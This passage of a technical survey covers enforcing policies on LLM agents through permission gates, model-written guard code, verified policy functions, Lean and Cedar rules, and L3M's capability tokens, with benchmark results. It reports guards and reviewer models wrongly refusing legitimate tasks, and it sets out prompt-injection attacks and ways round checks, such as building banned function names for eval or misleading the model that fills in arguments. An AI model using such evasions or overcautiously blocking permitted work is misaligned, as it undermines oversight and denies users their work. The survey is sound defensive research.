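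The payee rule works well for banking because users usually name the people they want to pay or have paid them before. Yu and colleagues used a similar rule for Slack, where a user might ask an agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the article's link by reading, and it would find an attacker's link the same way. The gate stopped every attack on the Slack tasks, but the agent's success rate without attacks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Progent can handle such tasks by expanding the permissions after the agent has read the message, but then someone has to judge whether each expansion is legitimate.

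### Guard code checked by generated tests

NOMOS limits the model to conditions that people have already programmed. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at IBM in which models write the checking code as well. This method is more flexible, but it gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

A model first matches each statement in the policy to the tools it affects and invents examples of requests that comply with or violate the statement. A person can review the results. The model then turns the examples into tests and writes a Python function, called a guard, for each statement. One test might try to book three economy seats when only two are left, with made-up data in place of the airline's response. If a guard fails a test, the model revises the guard until all the tests pass or the model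 runs out of attempts.

The researchers scored the finished guards on 61 tests they wrote themselves. Guards from GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% when people had matched the policy to the tools and 75% when a model had. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on prohibited ones, because some contained faulty code that stopped them from finishing. The generated tests, like other tests that a model writes for its own code, can't reveal a policy statement that the model misunderstood or left out. VeriGuard, a related system, proves that its policy code meets a formal contract instead of relying on tests.

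On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something prohibited, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. But these tasks can't measure how often the guards block legitimate requests. Kang and colleagues later tested the method on all 50 airline tasks with newer models. They also tested their own system, PolicyGuard, in which a second model reads the whole conversation before each change and decides whether to allow it. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four attempts.

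| Agent | No guard | Guard code | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Without the guards, Claude correctly refused in 23 of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. With them, it refused in all 24, but it completed only 5 of the 26 tasks that required a change, down from 13. The guards had few violations left to prevent, so their wrong refusals outweighed the benefit.

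Kang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the guards' lack of access to the conversation. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern the conversation, such as whether the customer has confirmed the booking. Zwerdling and colleagues designed the guards to have access to it, but Kang and colleagues say the generated code does not receive it. The second model does, and when they hid the conversation from one version of that model, the agent completed none of the tasks that required a change.

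A second model is slower, however. When Yu and colleagues built their own version, task success was about the same as with the NOMOS gate, but conversations took 74% longer. NOMOS can check for a confirmation without another model because it records the user's messages as facts.

Another remedy is to have people correct the rules. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafts rules from the τ²-bench policies, and people review and correct them. The study covers only the parts of the policies that software can enforce at the tool call, which came to 45 rules for 43 tools.

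### Revising rules before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions for each task with general rules that a model develops from experience. The model starts from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of failures. It tries to relax the rules if they blocked a legitimate task and tighten them if an attack succeeded. In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 revised the rules over ten rounds, people reviewed them, and the researchers froze them before testing.

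The rules do not refer to the text of a conversation directly. They use a fixed set of labels, such as whether an action sends data outside the organisation and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. This makes it possible to check all the combinations in advance. People write safety assertions, and an SMT solver called Z3 searches for a combination of labels *r* and a decision *v* that the rules *P* permit but an assertion *A* prohibits:

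∃ *r*, *v*: *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

If Z3 finds a counterexample, the rules need another revision. If none exists, the assertion holds for every combination of labels. But a language model assigns some of the labels while the agent is working. If it labels an attacker's account number as coming from the user, the rules will treat the number as the user's, and the proof doesn't protect against that error.

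Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks that often require the agent to act on what it reads. They developed the rules on half of each benchmark's task-attack pairs and tested them on the other half. These are the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent. They measured task success without attacks.

| | AgentDojo task success | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn task success | AgentDyn attack success |
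|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Progent completed more AgentDojo tasks than ActGov but far fewer on AgentDyn, where it is harder to tell from a request what the agent will need to do. ActGov had an advantage because it was developed using similar tasks and attacks, whereas Progent's model writes its permissions from scratch.

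The last row shows how much ActGov depends on this preparation. Rules developed on one benchmark stopped every attack on the other, but they also blocked most of the legitimate work. Some rules are very specific. One prevents an agent from checking a bank balance after a payment unless the task requires it. A company that adopted ActGov would probably need to develop new rules from its own tasks and revise them when its tools changed.

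Which model wrote the rules also affected task success much more than security. In a smaller experiment with five rounds and no human review, rules from three models all kept attack success on AgentDyn at or below 0.7%. The agent completed 53.3% of the ordinary tasks with DeepSeek's rules, but 31.7% and 28.3% with rules from the other two models.

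## Policy code proved against a formal contract

Guard code that passes its tests can still fail on an input that no test covers. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a policy function, which decides whether an agent may take an action. The model also writes a contract, a set of conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the contract on every input the contract covers.

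### From a request to a proved function

VeriGuard starts with a safety request in ordinary language and a description of the agent, including its task and the data it handles. It then works in four stages:

1. One model call writes a Python function and lists the arguments it needs. Another writes the conditions as if-then statements in English, covering both the actions to allow and the actions to refuse.
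2. The model looks for ambiguities, contradictions and hidden assumptions, and puts them to the user as questions. It uses the answers to revise the function and the conditions.
3. The model writes tests for the function, including unusual inputs such as empty strings. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and corrects the function.
4. The model translates the conditions into the notation of Nagini, a verifier for Python programs. If Nagini can't prove that the function meets them, it returns a counterexample or an error message, and the model revises the function or the conditions.

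Testing and proof each repeat until they succeed or reach a fixed number of attempts. The harness then runs the finished function before each of the agent's actions.

### A contract for company email

The example request in VeriGuard's instructions to the model is that an agent must not send email to addresses outside the company. Suppose the company's domain is example.com, and the model writes this simplified function, which receives the domain of each recipient:

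```python
def allow(domains):
    for d in domains:
        if d == "example.com":
            return True
    return False
```

The contract takes the form of a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare and written {pre} *p* {post}. It means that if the precondition is true before the program *p* runs, then *p* finishes and the postcondition is true afterwards. For a list of domains *D* and a result *r*, the email contract could be:

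{*D* is not empty} *r* = allow(*D*) {*r* is true if and only if every domain in *D* is example.com}

The function gives the right answer when all the recipients are inside the company or all are outside. But it returns true as soon as it finds one insider. A counterexample is the list `["example.com", "rival.com"]`. This list satisfies the precondition and the function returns true, but the postcondition requires false. Given this counterexample, the model can correct the function:

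```python
def allow(domains):
    for d in domains:
        if d != "example.com":
            return False
    return True
```

The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. The invariant is that every domain examined so far is example.com. It holds at the start, when the function has not examined any domains. If the next domain is also example.com, the invariant still holds. If not, the function returns false, which is correct because that recipient is outside the company. If the loop reaches the end, the invariant covers the whole list, so the function correctly returns true. This argument works for lists of any length.

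The words "if and only if" rule out both allowing email to outsiders and blocking email sent only to insiders. If the contract required only that every recipient be an insider whenever the result is true, a function that always returns false would satisfy it and block all email.

### Results on three benchmarks

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which attacks ten agents with prompt injections, false memories and backdoors in their plans. They compared it with a judge, a model that receives the same information and decides directly whether an action complies with the policy. The table shows averages over four types of attack.

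| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Task success, no defence | Task success, judge | Task success, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

The judge and VeriGuard both reduced attack success to 0% with every model, but agents' task completion rate was 12.5 to 23.1 percentage points higher with VeriGuard.

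Some of this advantage may come from what the harness does after a refusal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard's task success was 0% when the harness ended the task, 38.1% when it blocked the action and 44.6% when it blocked only the offending tool call. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised task success to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. The 63.3% in the table comes from combining the explanation with blocking the tool call. The judge's 40.2% is close to VeriGuard's scores with blocking alone, and the paper does not specify how the harness responded to the judge's refusals.

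The VeriGuard paper also tests the system's stages by adding them one at a time, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first draft of the policy function lowered average attack success from 53.5% to about 10%. Clarifying the request and testing the code lowered it to 0%, so adding the proof could not lower it further. The experiment supports having a model write and test policy code, but it provides almost no evidence that the proof improves security. A proof could still matter for rare inputs that the benchmark doesn't contain.

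The other two benchmarks test access control. In EICU-AC, a hospital assistant must refuse questions that require data the user's role is not allowed to access. VeriGuard made the right decision every time with each of three models. Mind2Web-SC bars certain users from certain web activities. VeriGuard's accuracy there was 95.1% to 97.2%, slightly below the 98.4% reported for AGrail, which uses a model to check actions and learns from experience.

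On Mind2Web-SC, VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong. These errors must have come from contracts that didn't match the rules or from functions that received the wrong arguments, unless some functions were used without a finished proof.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that if the arguments satisfy the precondition, the function's answer satisfies the postcondition. It does not show that the contract matches the request or that the arguments match what the agent is about to do, both of which depend on a language model.

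Suppose the function and the contract for the email policy both cover only the addresses in the "To" field and ignore blind copies. The proof succeeds, but the agent can still send a blind copy to rival.com. Like a program and its tests, the function and the contract can share a mistake because the same kind of model writes both. In later rounds, the model also has the previous version of the function as input when it rewrites the contract's conditions, which makes the two even less independent.

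A counterexample does not always lead to better code either, because the model may change the contract instead. If it weakened the email contract to require only that at least one recipient is an insider whenever the function returns true, the original faulty function would pass. Weak specifications let wrong Dafny programs through in the same way.

Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's value depends on a user checking that the conditions match what the user meant. But VeriGuard also has an autonomous mode, in which the model answers its own questions by choosing the most plausible reading. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes how a plausible reading can be wrong. A model asked to remove duplicates from a list will typically keep one copy of each number, but the user may have wanted to remove every number that appears more than once.

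The remaining gap is at run time, when the policy function gets its arguments from another model call instead of reading the tool call directly. Before each check, the model fills in the arguments from the agent's input, output and other context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to email two people but gives only one address, so the model has to find the other in the agent's earlier work. If it picks the wrong address, the function checks the wrong person. If it finds no recipients, the list is empty, the precondition is false, and the corrected email function would return true.

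This step also brings back the accumulating errors that code was supposed to prevent, because the model has to fill in the arguments correctly on every check. An attacker could also write text to mislead this model rather than the agent. ASB's attacks target the agent, so the 0% attack success rate is weak evidence about this risk. NOMOS avoids the problem by taking arguments directly from the tool call, and Yu and colleagues cite VeriGuard's extra model call as a difference between the two systems.

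Several of VeriGuard's developers later narrowed this step in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026). A model converts each action into a record with eight fields, such as the recipient, the data and the purpose. The fields accept only values from a fixed list, and the model enters "unknown" when the evidence is missing. The researchers state that their guarantees apply only after this conversion, because the model can still make mistakes during it.

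VEPA also handles errors in the rules differently. A model proposes new rules after failures, and software rejects any set in which two rules give opposite decisions on the same action. A rule that passes takes effect only once enough labelled examples support it, and it stops applying if later examples contradict it. Checking rules against examples can reveal a misreading that a proof would miss, but someone has to supply the correct labels.

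### Rules written in Lean

Two systems from November 2026, LEANGUARD and Tether, use rules written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They avoid some of VeriGuard's gaps by proving different things and relying less on a model at run time.

*LEANGUARD* allows a tool call only if at least one permit covers it, it meets every requirement that applies, no prohibition applies, and the software can read all the evidence it needs. These rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring an agent to look up an order before changing it. The Lean proof establishes that the software's decision always agrees with the logical meaning of the rules. It does not establish that the rules agree with the airline's or shop's written policy, so it would not catch a mistake in the model's draft of the rules that the human reviewers missed.

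Five Qwen models were tested on the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed a record, and with it they made none. The zero is expected, because LEANGUARD blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation.

Results from a separate judge model are less clear-cut. It flagged a policy violation in 9.7% of the unguarded conversations, 5.6% of the guarded ones, and 6.5% when LEANGUARD also explained its refusals to the agent. The researchers examined the 88 conversations behind the 6.5% figure. Some of the judge's objections were mistaken, but others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into rules. In some cases, LEANGUARD had incorrect evidence that the customer had agreed to a change. A model simulated the confirmation screen in these experiments, so its errors could register permission the customer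 had not given.

Enforcement had little effect on how many of these tasks agents completed. They completed 72.7% without LEANGUARD and 70.9% with it when refusals came with explanations, a difference that is not statistically significant. The rate fell to 68.9% when refusals came without explanations. On DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had no permission to change anything in that test, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

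*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that run commands in a terminal. The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, an agent might upload a harmless report, copy a confidential file over it, and then run the same upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the first is safe.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and records what it does. The changes become permanent only if the rules allow everything the command did. When the agent copies the confidential file, the report receives that file's "sensitive" label, and the rules block the second upload. Tether therefore gets its facts from the computer's behaviour rather than from a model's reading of the agent's text.

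Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system-administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers added Tether's rules to Auto Mode's instructions, it caught 89.2% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. Part of the difference arises because the text of a command doesn't show what a script inside it will do.

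The 344 attacks exclude those that used background processes or databases and those that depend on the meaning of a file, such as adding malicious code to a program the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would need a model to inspect the content.

A language model proposed Tether's rules from a set of safety goals and revised them based on their performance on benchmark recordings, so the error rates may be higher on new kinds of tasks. The final policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, which makes it hard to check by reading, so the researchers also stated seven properties it must have. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. A model helped write the proofs of these properties, and Lean checked them. The properties hold for permitted action sequences of any length.

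| | VeriGuard | LEANGUARD | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model, with answers from a user if one is available | A model drafts them and people correct them | A model drafts and revises them using recorded runs |
| What the proof establishes | The function meets a contract that a model wrote | The software applies the rules as written | The rules have seven stated safety properties |
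| Source of the facts at run time | A model reads the agent's text | The organisation's records, with a model simulating customer confirmations | Software observes what each command does |

Tether's approach makes human review easier, because a person can check seven short statements more reliably than 24 rules with exceptions. But these statements have specification gaps too. For example, a guarantee about secret data does not protect a confidential file that nobody has labelled as secret.

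### Translation as the unverified link

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this difficulty affects the whole field. Software can enforce a formal policy reliably, but people usually state what they want in ordinary language, and most systems that translate ordinary language into formal policy rely on an unchecked model call. For example, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) can translate instructions into formal rules, but its guarantees assume that the rules represent what the user intended.

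A correct translation of the ordinary-language policy into a formal one would give the same decision as the original for every action in every situation the agent could reach. Software can compute the formal policy's decision, but the decision the original calls for depends on what people meant by it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes weaker goals that researchers might reach. Someone has to define terms such as "sensitive data" and "trusted site" before the two policies can be compared. Restricting how people write policies might make automatic comparisons more reliable, though they could still be wrong. A translator should also have a limit on how far its rules can depart from the text, and be able to update the rules as the task changes.

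Published error rates suggest that the gap can be large. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Safety rules are often simpler than planning problems, so these rates may not apply to them.

### From instructions to Cedar policies

Much of the work on translating safety rules uses Cedar, a language Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for writing access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action on a resource, and a forbidding rule overrides any permission. Software can compare two Cedar policies over all possible requests and find a request on which they differ, if there is one. AWS offers a tool that translates rules written in ordinary language into Cedar. A gateway outside the agent blocks every tool call that the policies don't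 allow.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro translate an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records into Cedar code. Cedar's tools checked the code for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while another model judged whether it matched the policy's text. The generated code covered more of the 88 rules than an earlier team's handwritten code, which covered 23.

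A policy that covers more rules may still translate them incorrectly. In replays of ordinary tasks, the Cedar policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that banned all changes would have blocked all 259, yet Mondl and colleagues present the result as strong enforcement. Two of the rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change, each fired 416 times. As with the NOMOS replays, the results don't show whether the agent could still do its job by asking for confirmation after a refusal.

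*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested translations against policies known to be correct. Before a model writes the policy, the system sets floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The policy passes when *L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*, where *L* is the set of requests in the floors, *P* is the set the policy allows, and *U* is the set the ceilings permit.

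In Vatsa and colleagues' main example, band members and a producer may download tracks from an album, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they removed the embargo rule from a finished policy, the software returned a counterexample in which the producer downloaded an embargoed track. AutoCedar then prompts the model to tighten the policy. The model can't pass by changing what the policy is checked against, as VeriGuard's model can by revising its contract.

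The formal contract comes from small conditions that a model writes, each tied to a sentence in the original document. A reviewer reads each condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. The reviewer also has to approve the vocabulary used in the conditions. If it records only that someone is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band could download another band's album, and no later check would detect the error.

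On 200 test cases, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because their targets were wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow something it should have denied, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A model wrote the test requirements from structured descriptions, which made them clearer than most real documents.

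Vatsa and colleagues also tested AutoCedar on 316 requests taken from real requirements for a hospital, a university and a conference system. It produced a policy that could express the request and decide it correctly in 268 cases, while direct generation did so in 109. A model can act as the reviewer, and the researchers have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. People might catch more of the bad targets, or they might approve them out of habit.

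Other researchers look for mistranslations without a correct policy to compare against. One method translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. According to *claimcheck* (2026), the idea builds on an early finding that a model translated formal statements into English far more reliably than it translated English into formal statements.

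*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) includes a small human check of this method. One of the researchers read 25 translated rules and judged that 1 of the 14 that had passed was not fully faithful to the original, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed. The difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the failed rules were faithful, so the method can raise many false alarms. It can also miss a misreading that stays the same in both directions of translation.

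*claimcheck* describes two systems, nl2spec and ARTEMIS, that involve the user in the translation instead. The user accepts or rejects either the translation of each part of a sentence or a sequence of events that one reading of the sentence allows and another forbids. A person who can't read a formal rule can still decide whether a particular email should go out.

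## Tools an agent writes for itself under fixed permissions

A model can also write new tools for itself, while people and ordinary software limit what any tool may do. New tools help an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but they could give it powers nobody intended.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system designed to prevent this. Its harness and the tools its agents write are all in Lean, the language LEANGUARD uses for its tool-call rules. A type checker examines each new tool before the harness loads it. Type checkers normally confirm, without running a program, that its functions receive and return the right kinds of data. In L3M, a tool's type also lists the parts of the computer the tool can reach.

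The researchers assume that an attacker has already taken over the model through prompt injection. Even then, the model should be able to do only what its permissions allow, though it can still do damage within them.

### Capability tokens

An agent's permissions are called its grant. A person writes the first grant, and the harness stores it where the agent can't change it. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. A token is a value that a function must receive before it can act on the outside world. Each token carries its own limits. For example, the file token lists the directories the agent may use, and the network token lists the websites it may contact.

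The function that fetches web pages, for example, takes a network token and an address, and rejects any address the token doesn't cover. An agent without a network token has no web-fetching tool. Hostile text can cause the model to request a page, but it can't create the token. Only one part of L3M's code can make each kind of token, and an automatic check rejects any other code that tries to make one.

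### From repeated steps to a new tool

Suppose an agent has to collect all the comments marked TODO in a project with 300 files. With its ordinary tools, it reads the files a few at a time, and all their text passes through the model. It can instead write a program, `todos.lean`, which in outline contains:

```text
description:  List the TODO comments under src/
footprint:    FsReadEffects
run:          read each file under src/ and return the lines with TODO
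```

The footprint is the program's permission request. `FsReadEffects` covers reading files in the agent's own directories and nothing else. The harness then makes three checks:

1. **Form.** The program must be a single expression that uses only approved parts of Lean. The harness checks its form before compiling it, because compiling Lean can itself run code.
2. **Type.** The program can act only through functions the harness supplies, and only those its footprint lists. If `todos.lean` tried to fetch a web page, it would not compile.
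3. **Permissions.** The footprint must contain only kinds of access that L3M allows in self-written tools, and the agent must hold the matching tokens.

If the program passes, it becomes a tool called `Program_todos` the next time the agent starts. The tool reads the files without calling the model, and the model reads only the resulting list.

The footprint is a constraint the model writes for itself, and the type checker enforces it on the model's code. The grant, which the model does not write, sets the outer limit. The model gains nothing by misstating the footprint. If it leaves out something the program uses, the program won't compile, and if it lists something the agent has no token for, the harness won't offer the tool.

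None of these checks establishes that the tool works. A program that overlooks comments written as "todo" in lower case would pass all three.

### Permissions narrow when agents start other agents

An agent can start another agent, called its child, and request a grant for it. If the request includes anything the parent's own grant doesn't, the harness refuses the whole request instead of trimming it. An agent can't issue a grant to itself, and if it writes a tool that starts agents, the harness checks the tool's requests in the same way.

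Parents also lend their children part of their budget, which L3M counts in model calls, so creating more agents doesn't increase the total number of calls available. If a parent with 100 calls lends 40 to one child and 30 to another, it keeps 30, and the harness rejects a further loan of 50.

### Dividing a job so that no one can misuse it alone

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can both write a program and run it can run anything an attacker asks it to write. L3M divides such pairs of permissions between different agents or between an agent and a person, a principle called separation of duties.

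A Makefile, for example, lists the commands that build a piece of software. An agent may edit one, but only a person can approve it. The approval records a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Before each build, the harness recalculates the hash. If even one character has changed, the hashes differ and the harness will not build the software until a person approves the new version. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, can in principle revise the linters that constrain it.

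Anyone can write a bug report, so an agent that reads them may encounter hostile instructions. L3M addresses this with a quarantined reader. The agent calls a program it has written, which fetches the report and gives it to a new child agent with no project files or network access. The program also sends the child one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program returns only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the calling agent, and converts any other reply or a failure to "unclear".

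Instructions in the report can take over the child, but the child has nothing to misuse. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 20 calls can pass on at most about 32 bits, assuming the timing of the replies reveals nothing more. This limits how much an attacker can influence the main agent, but the answers can still be wrong.

When Baya's programs pass reviews to a model without tools, they use a form of an older design, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls the dual-LLM pattern. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows the model that reads the untrusted text to return only certain types of data, such as a choice from a fixed list, and excludes free text.

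*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of how free text can leak private information. A quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, hostile text makes it quote the user's private notes, and the surrounding program sends the reply. Short answers can reveal private information too. If a program sends a 1 after one answer and a 0 after another, the recipient learns which answer the program received, even though neither number contains private text.

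A similar division can protect private data. One agent has a company's source code but no network access, and another has network access but no source code. If the first sends the second a single message of exactly 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits about the code can leave the company, however many websites the second agent visits. L3M can give the agents separate permissions, but it doesn't yet enforce a limit on the messages between them.

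L3M doesn't force people to use the quarantined reader or the two-agent split. A person can still give one agent both the source code and unrestricted network access.

### What the theorems cover

L3M's developers proved theorems about the checks in its code, and Lean's kernel verified the proofs. Each theorem covers one check.

| What the theorem establishes | What it depends on or leaves open |
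|---|---|
| A file path can't lead out of the agent's directories | It covers the text of the path. A separate check at run time handles links that point elsewhere. |
| The harness creates only tokens that the grant allows | Build checks, not a proof, prevent other code from forging tokens. |
| A child's first grant never exceeds its parent's | It doesn't cover grants that people add later. |
| Parent and children together can't exceed the parent's budget | It covers one round of loans, not later loans and repayments. |
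| An admitted program uses only approved constants | It covers only the constants the program names directly. |
| By default, the harness reviews every tool whose effects it can't undo and no token limits | It doesn't establish that the reviewer decides correctly. |
| The harness can restore a file an agent has edited | It assumes that Git, which stores the old version, returns it unchanged. |

A constant in Lean is any named definition, such as a function. If `todos.lean` calls a function that lists files, the theorem covers that function's name but not what the function itself calls. The harness is supposed to check that too, but no theorem covers the whole loading process. Eisenach and colleagues support the rest with tests and arguments about the design, and they acknowledge that nobody has proved a malicious program can't affect the computer while it loads.

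While writing the proofs, the developers also found that an agent's permissions can exceed the grant of the first agent in its family, because a child receives access to its parent's own branches in Git, which the parent's grant doesn't list. They proved that the simpler claim, that every agent's permissions fit within the first agent's grant, is false and replaced it with one that allows for this access.

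### How much agents can do without review

By default, L3M lets an agent act without review if the harness can undo the action or a token limits its reach. Editing a file in the agent's own directory qualifies because the harness keeps the old version. Sending code to an approved server qualifies because a person chose the server, even though the agent can't take the code back. An agent that can read a password could therefore include it in that code and send it without review.

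The harness reviews shell commands because a shell can run almost any program. A second model reads the command and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the command is safe. The agent can then run the command if it was judged safe, withdraw it, switch to an unreviewed tool, or defend the command if the reviewer objected. If they still disagree after another round, the harness asks a person.

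Eisenach and colleagues measured how much these limits reduced agents' performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every agent used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The table counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. No person took part, so the harness applied a preset yes or no to every unresolved disagreement.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt |
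|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 million |
| L3M, shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 million |
| L3M, shell, review, disagreements approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 million |
| L3M, shell, review, disagreements refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 million |
| L3M, no shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 million |
| L3M, no shell or self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 million |

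Without the shell, none of the agent's actions needed review, but it solved about two-thirds as many tasks. The number of successful attempts fell more sharply, from 34 to 18.

The self-written tools made little measurable difference. The scores of 27.0% and 24.3% correspond to ten tasks and nine, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Agents used such tools in five of the 18 successful attempts, although the researchers had not adjusted the instructions to encourage tool use. Successful attempts also took more model calls when the tools were available, so the experiment doesn't show the savings expected from the TODO example. The agents may have solved different tasks in the two conditions, which makes the call counts hard to compare.

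Review didn't noticeably change the number of tasks solved, but it increased model calls by about 85% and tokens by about 50% per attempt. Reviewed commands took a median of 8.6 seconds longer. About 6% of reviewed commands led the agent to switch to an unreviewed tool, the agent withdrew another 2%, and 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle.

The reviewer initially objected to about a third of the commands, but in about nine in ten second rounds it judged the command safe. Its first objections may have been too cautious, or the agent may have persuaded it to drop valid ones. The experiment contained no attacks, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often review prevents harm.

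Claude Code's lead over L3M comes partly from differences unrelated to permissions. Its shell had internet access, unlike L3M's, and nobody had yet tuned L3M's instructions. Comparing L3M with and without a shell better shows how much the limits reduce performance.

### Screening code with a list

A simpler way to limit model-written code is to ban dangerous functions by name. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), from Adobe, does this. Claude Code writes and revises Python harnesses for tasks such as mathematics and database queries, and the system searches for ones that are accurate and safe and use few tokens.

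Before a harness runs, software called AST-Guard searches its code for banned names. These include modules that use files or the network and functions such as `open`, which opens a file, and `eval`, which runs text as code. Accepted harnesses run in a sandbox with limits on time, tokens and model calls.

The harnesses scored a perfect 1.00 for code safety, but this was guaranteed because the score measures whether code passes AST-Guard's checks, and AST-Guard had already rejected any code that failed. An earlier method without the guard averaged 0.62 on the seven tasks for which it wrote harnesses. It scored zero on two of them because its code was not valid Python, so the lower average doesn't mean its code was more dangerous.

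Mukherjee and Tanjim separately measured whether the finished system refused requests unsafe for a particular user, such as a request for alcohol from someone with hepatitis, while still helping others. MoMHa scored 0.781, compared with 0.569 for the earlier method, which considered only accuracy. These tests cover what the model tells users and don't show whether the harness's code could escape its limits.

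Like other static checks, a list of banned names can miss anything its author forgot, and it can't examine code that doesn't exist until the program runs. For mathematics, MoMHa permits `eval` so that harnesses can calculate expressions such as `"3 * (4 + 5)"`. But a program could join pieces of text into the name of a banned function and pass the result to `eval`. AST-Guard would check only the harmless fragments, so the sandbox would be the only remaining protection. The paper's list of sandbox limits doesn't include a block on network access.

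A type system like L3M's lets code reach only what the harness has given it, rather than banning specific functions. A program without the right token can't make use of a function, even if nobody thought to ban it.

Type systems also need some bans. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, check model-written Scala code before it runs. They warn that a program can get around the types by looking up functions by name while it runs or by starting an outside program. Scala's safe mode forbids both. The list of bans is short, and it doesn't have to grow with every new library because it concerns the language itself.

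Types can also track information from one step to the next. With only a list of permitted actions, an agent allowed to read files and send messages could send a file's contents in a message. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put secret text in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no access to files, the network or the screen. An agent can have a trusted model summarise a secret report, but the summary stays in the wrapper.

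Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using injected instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The wrapper doesn't cover leaks through timing, and an outside program the agent is allowed to start can do things the types don't track.

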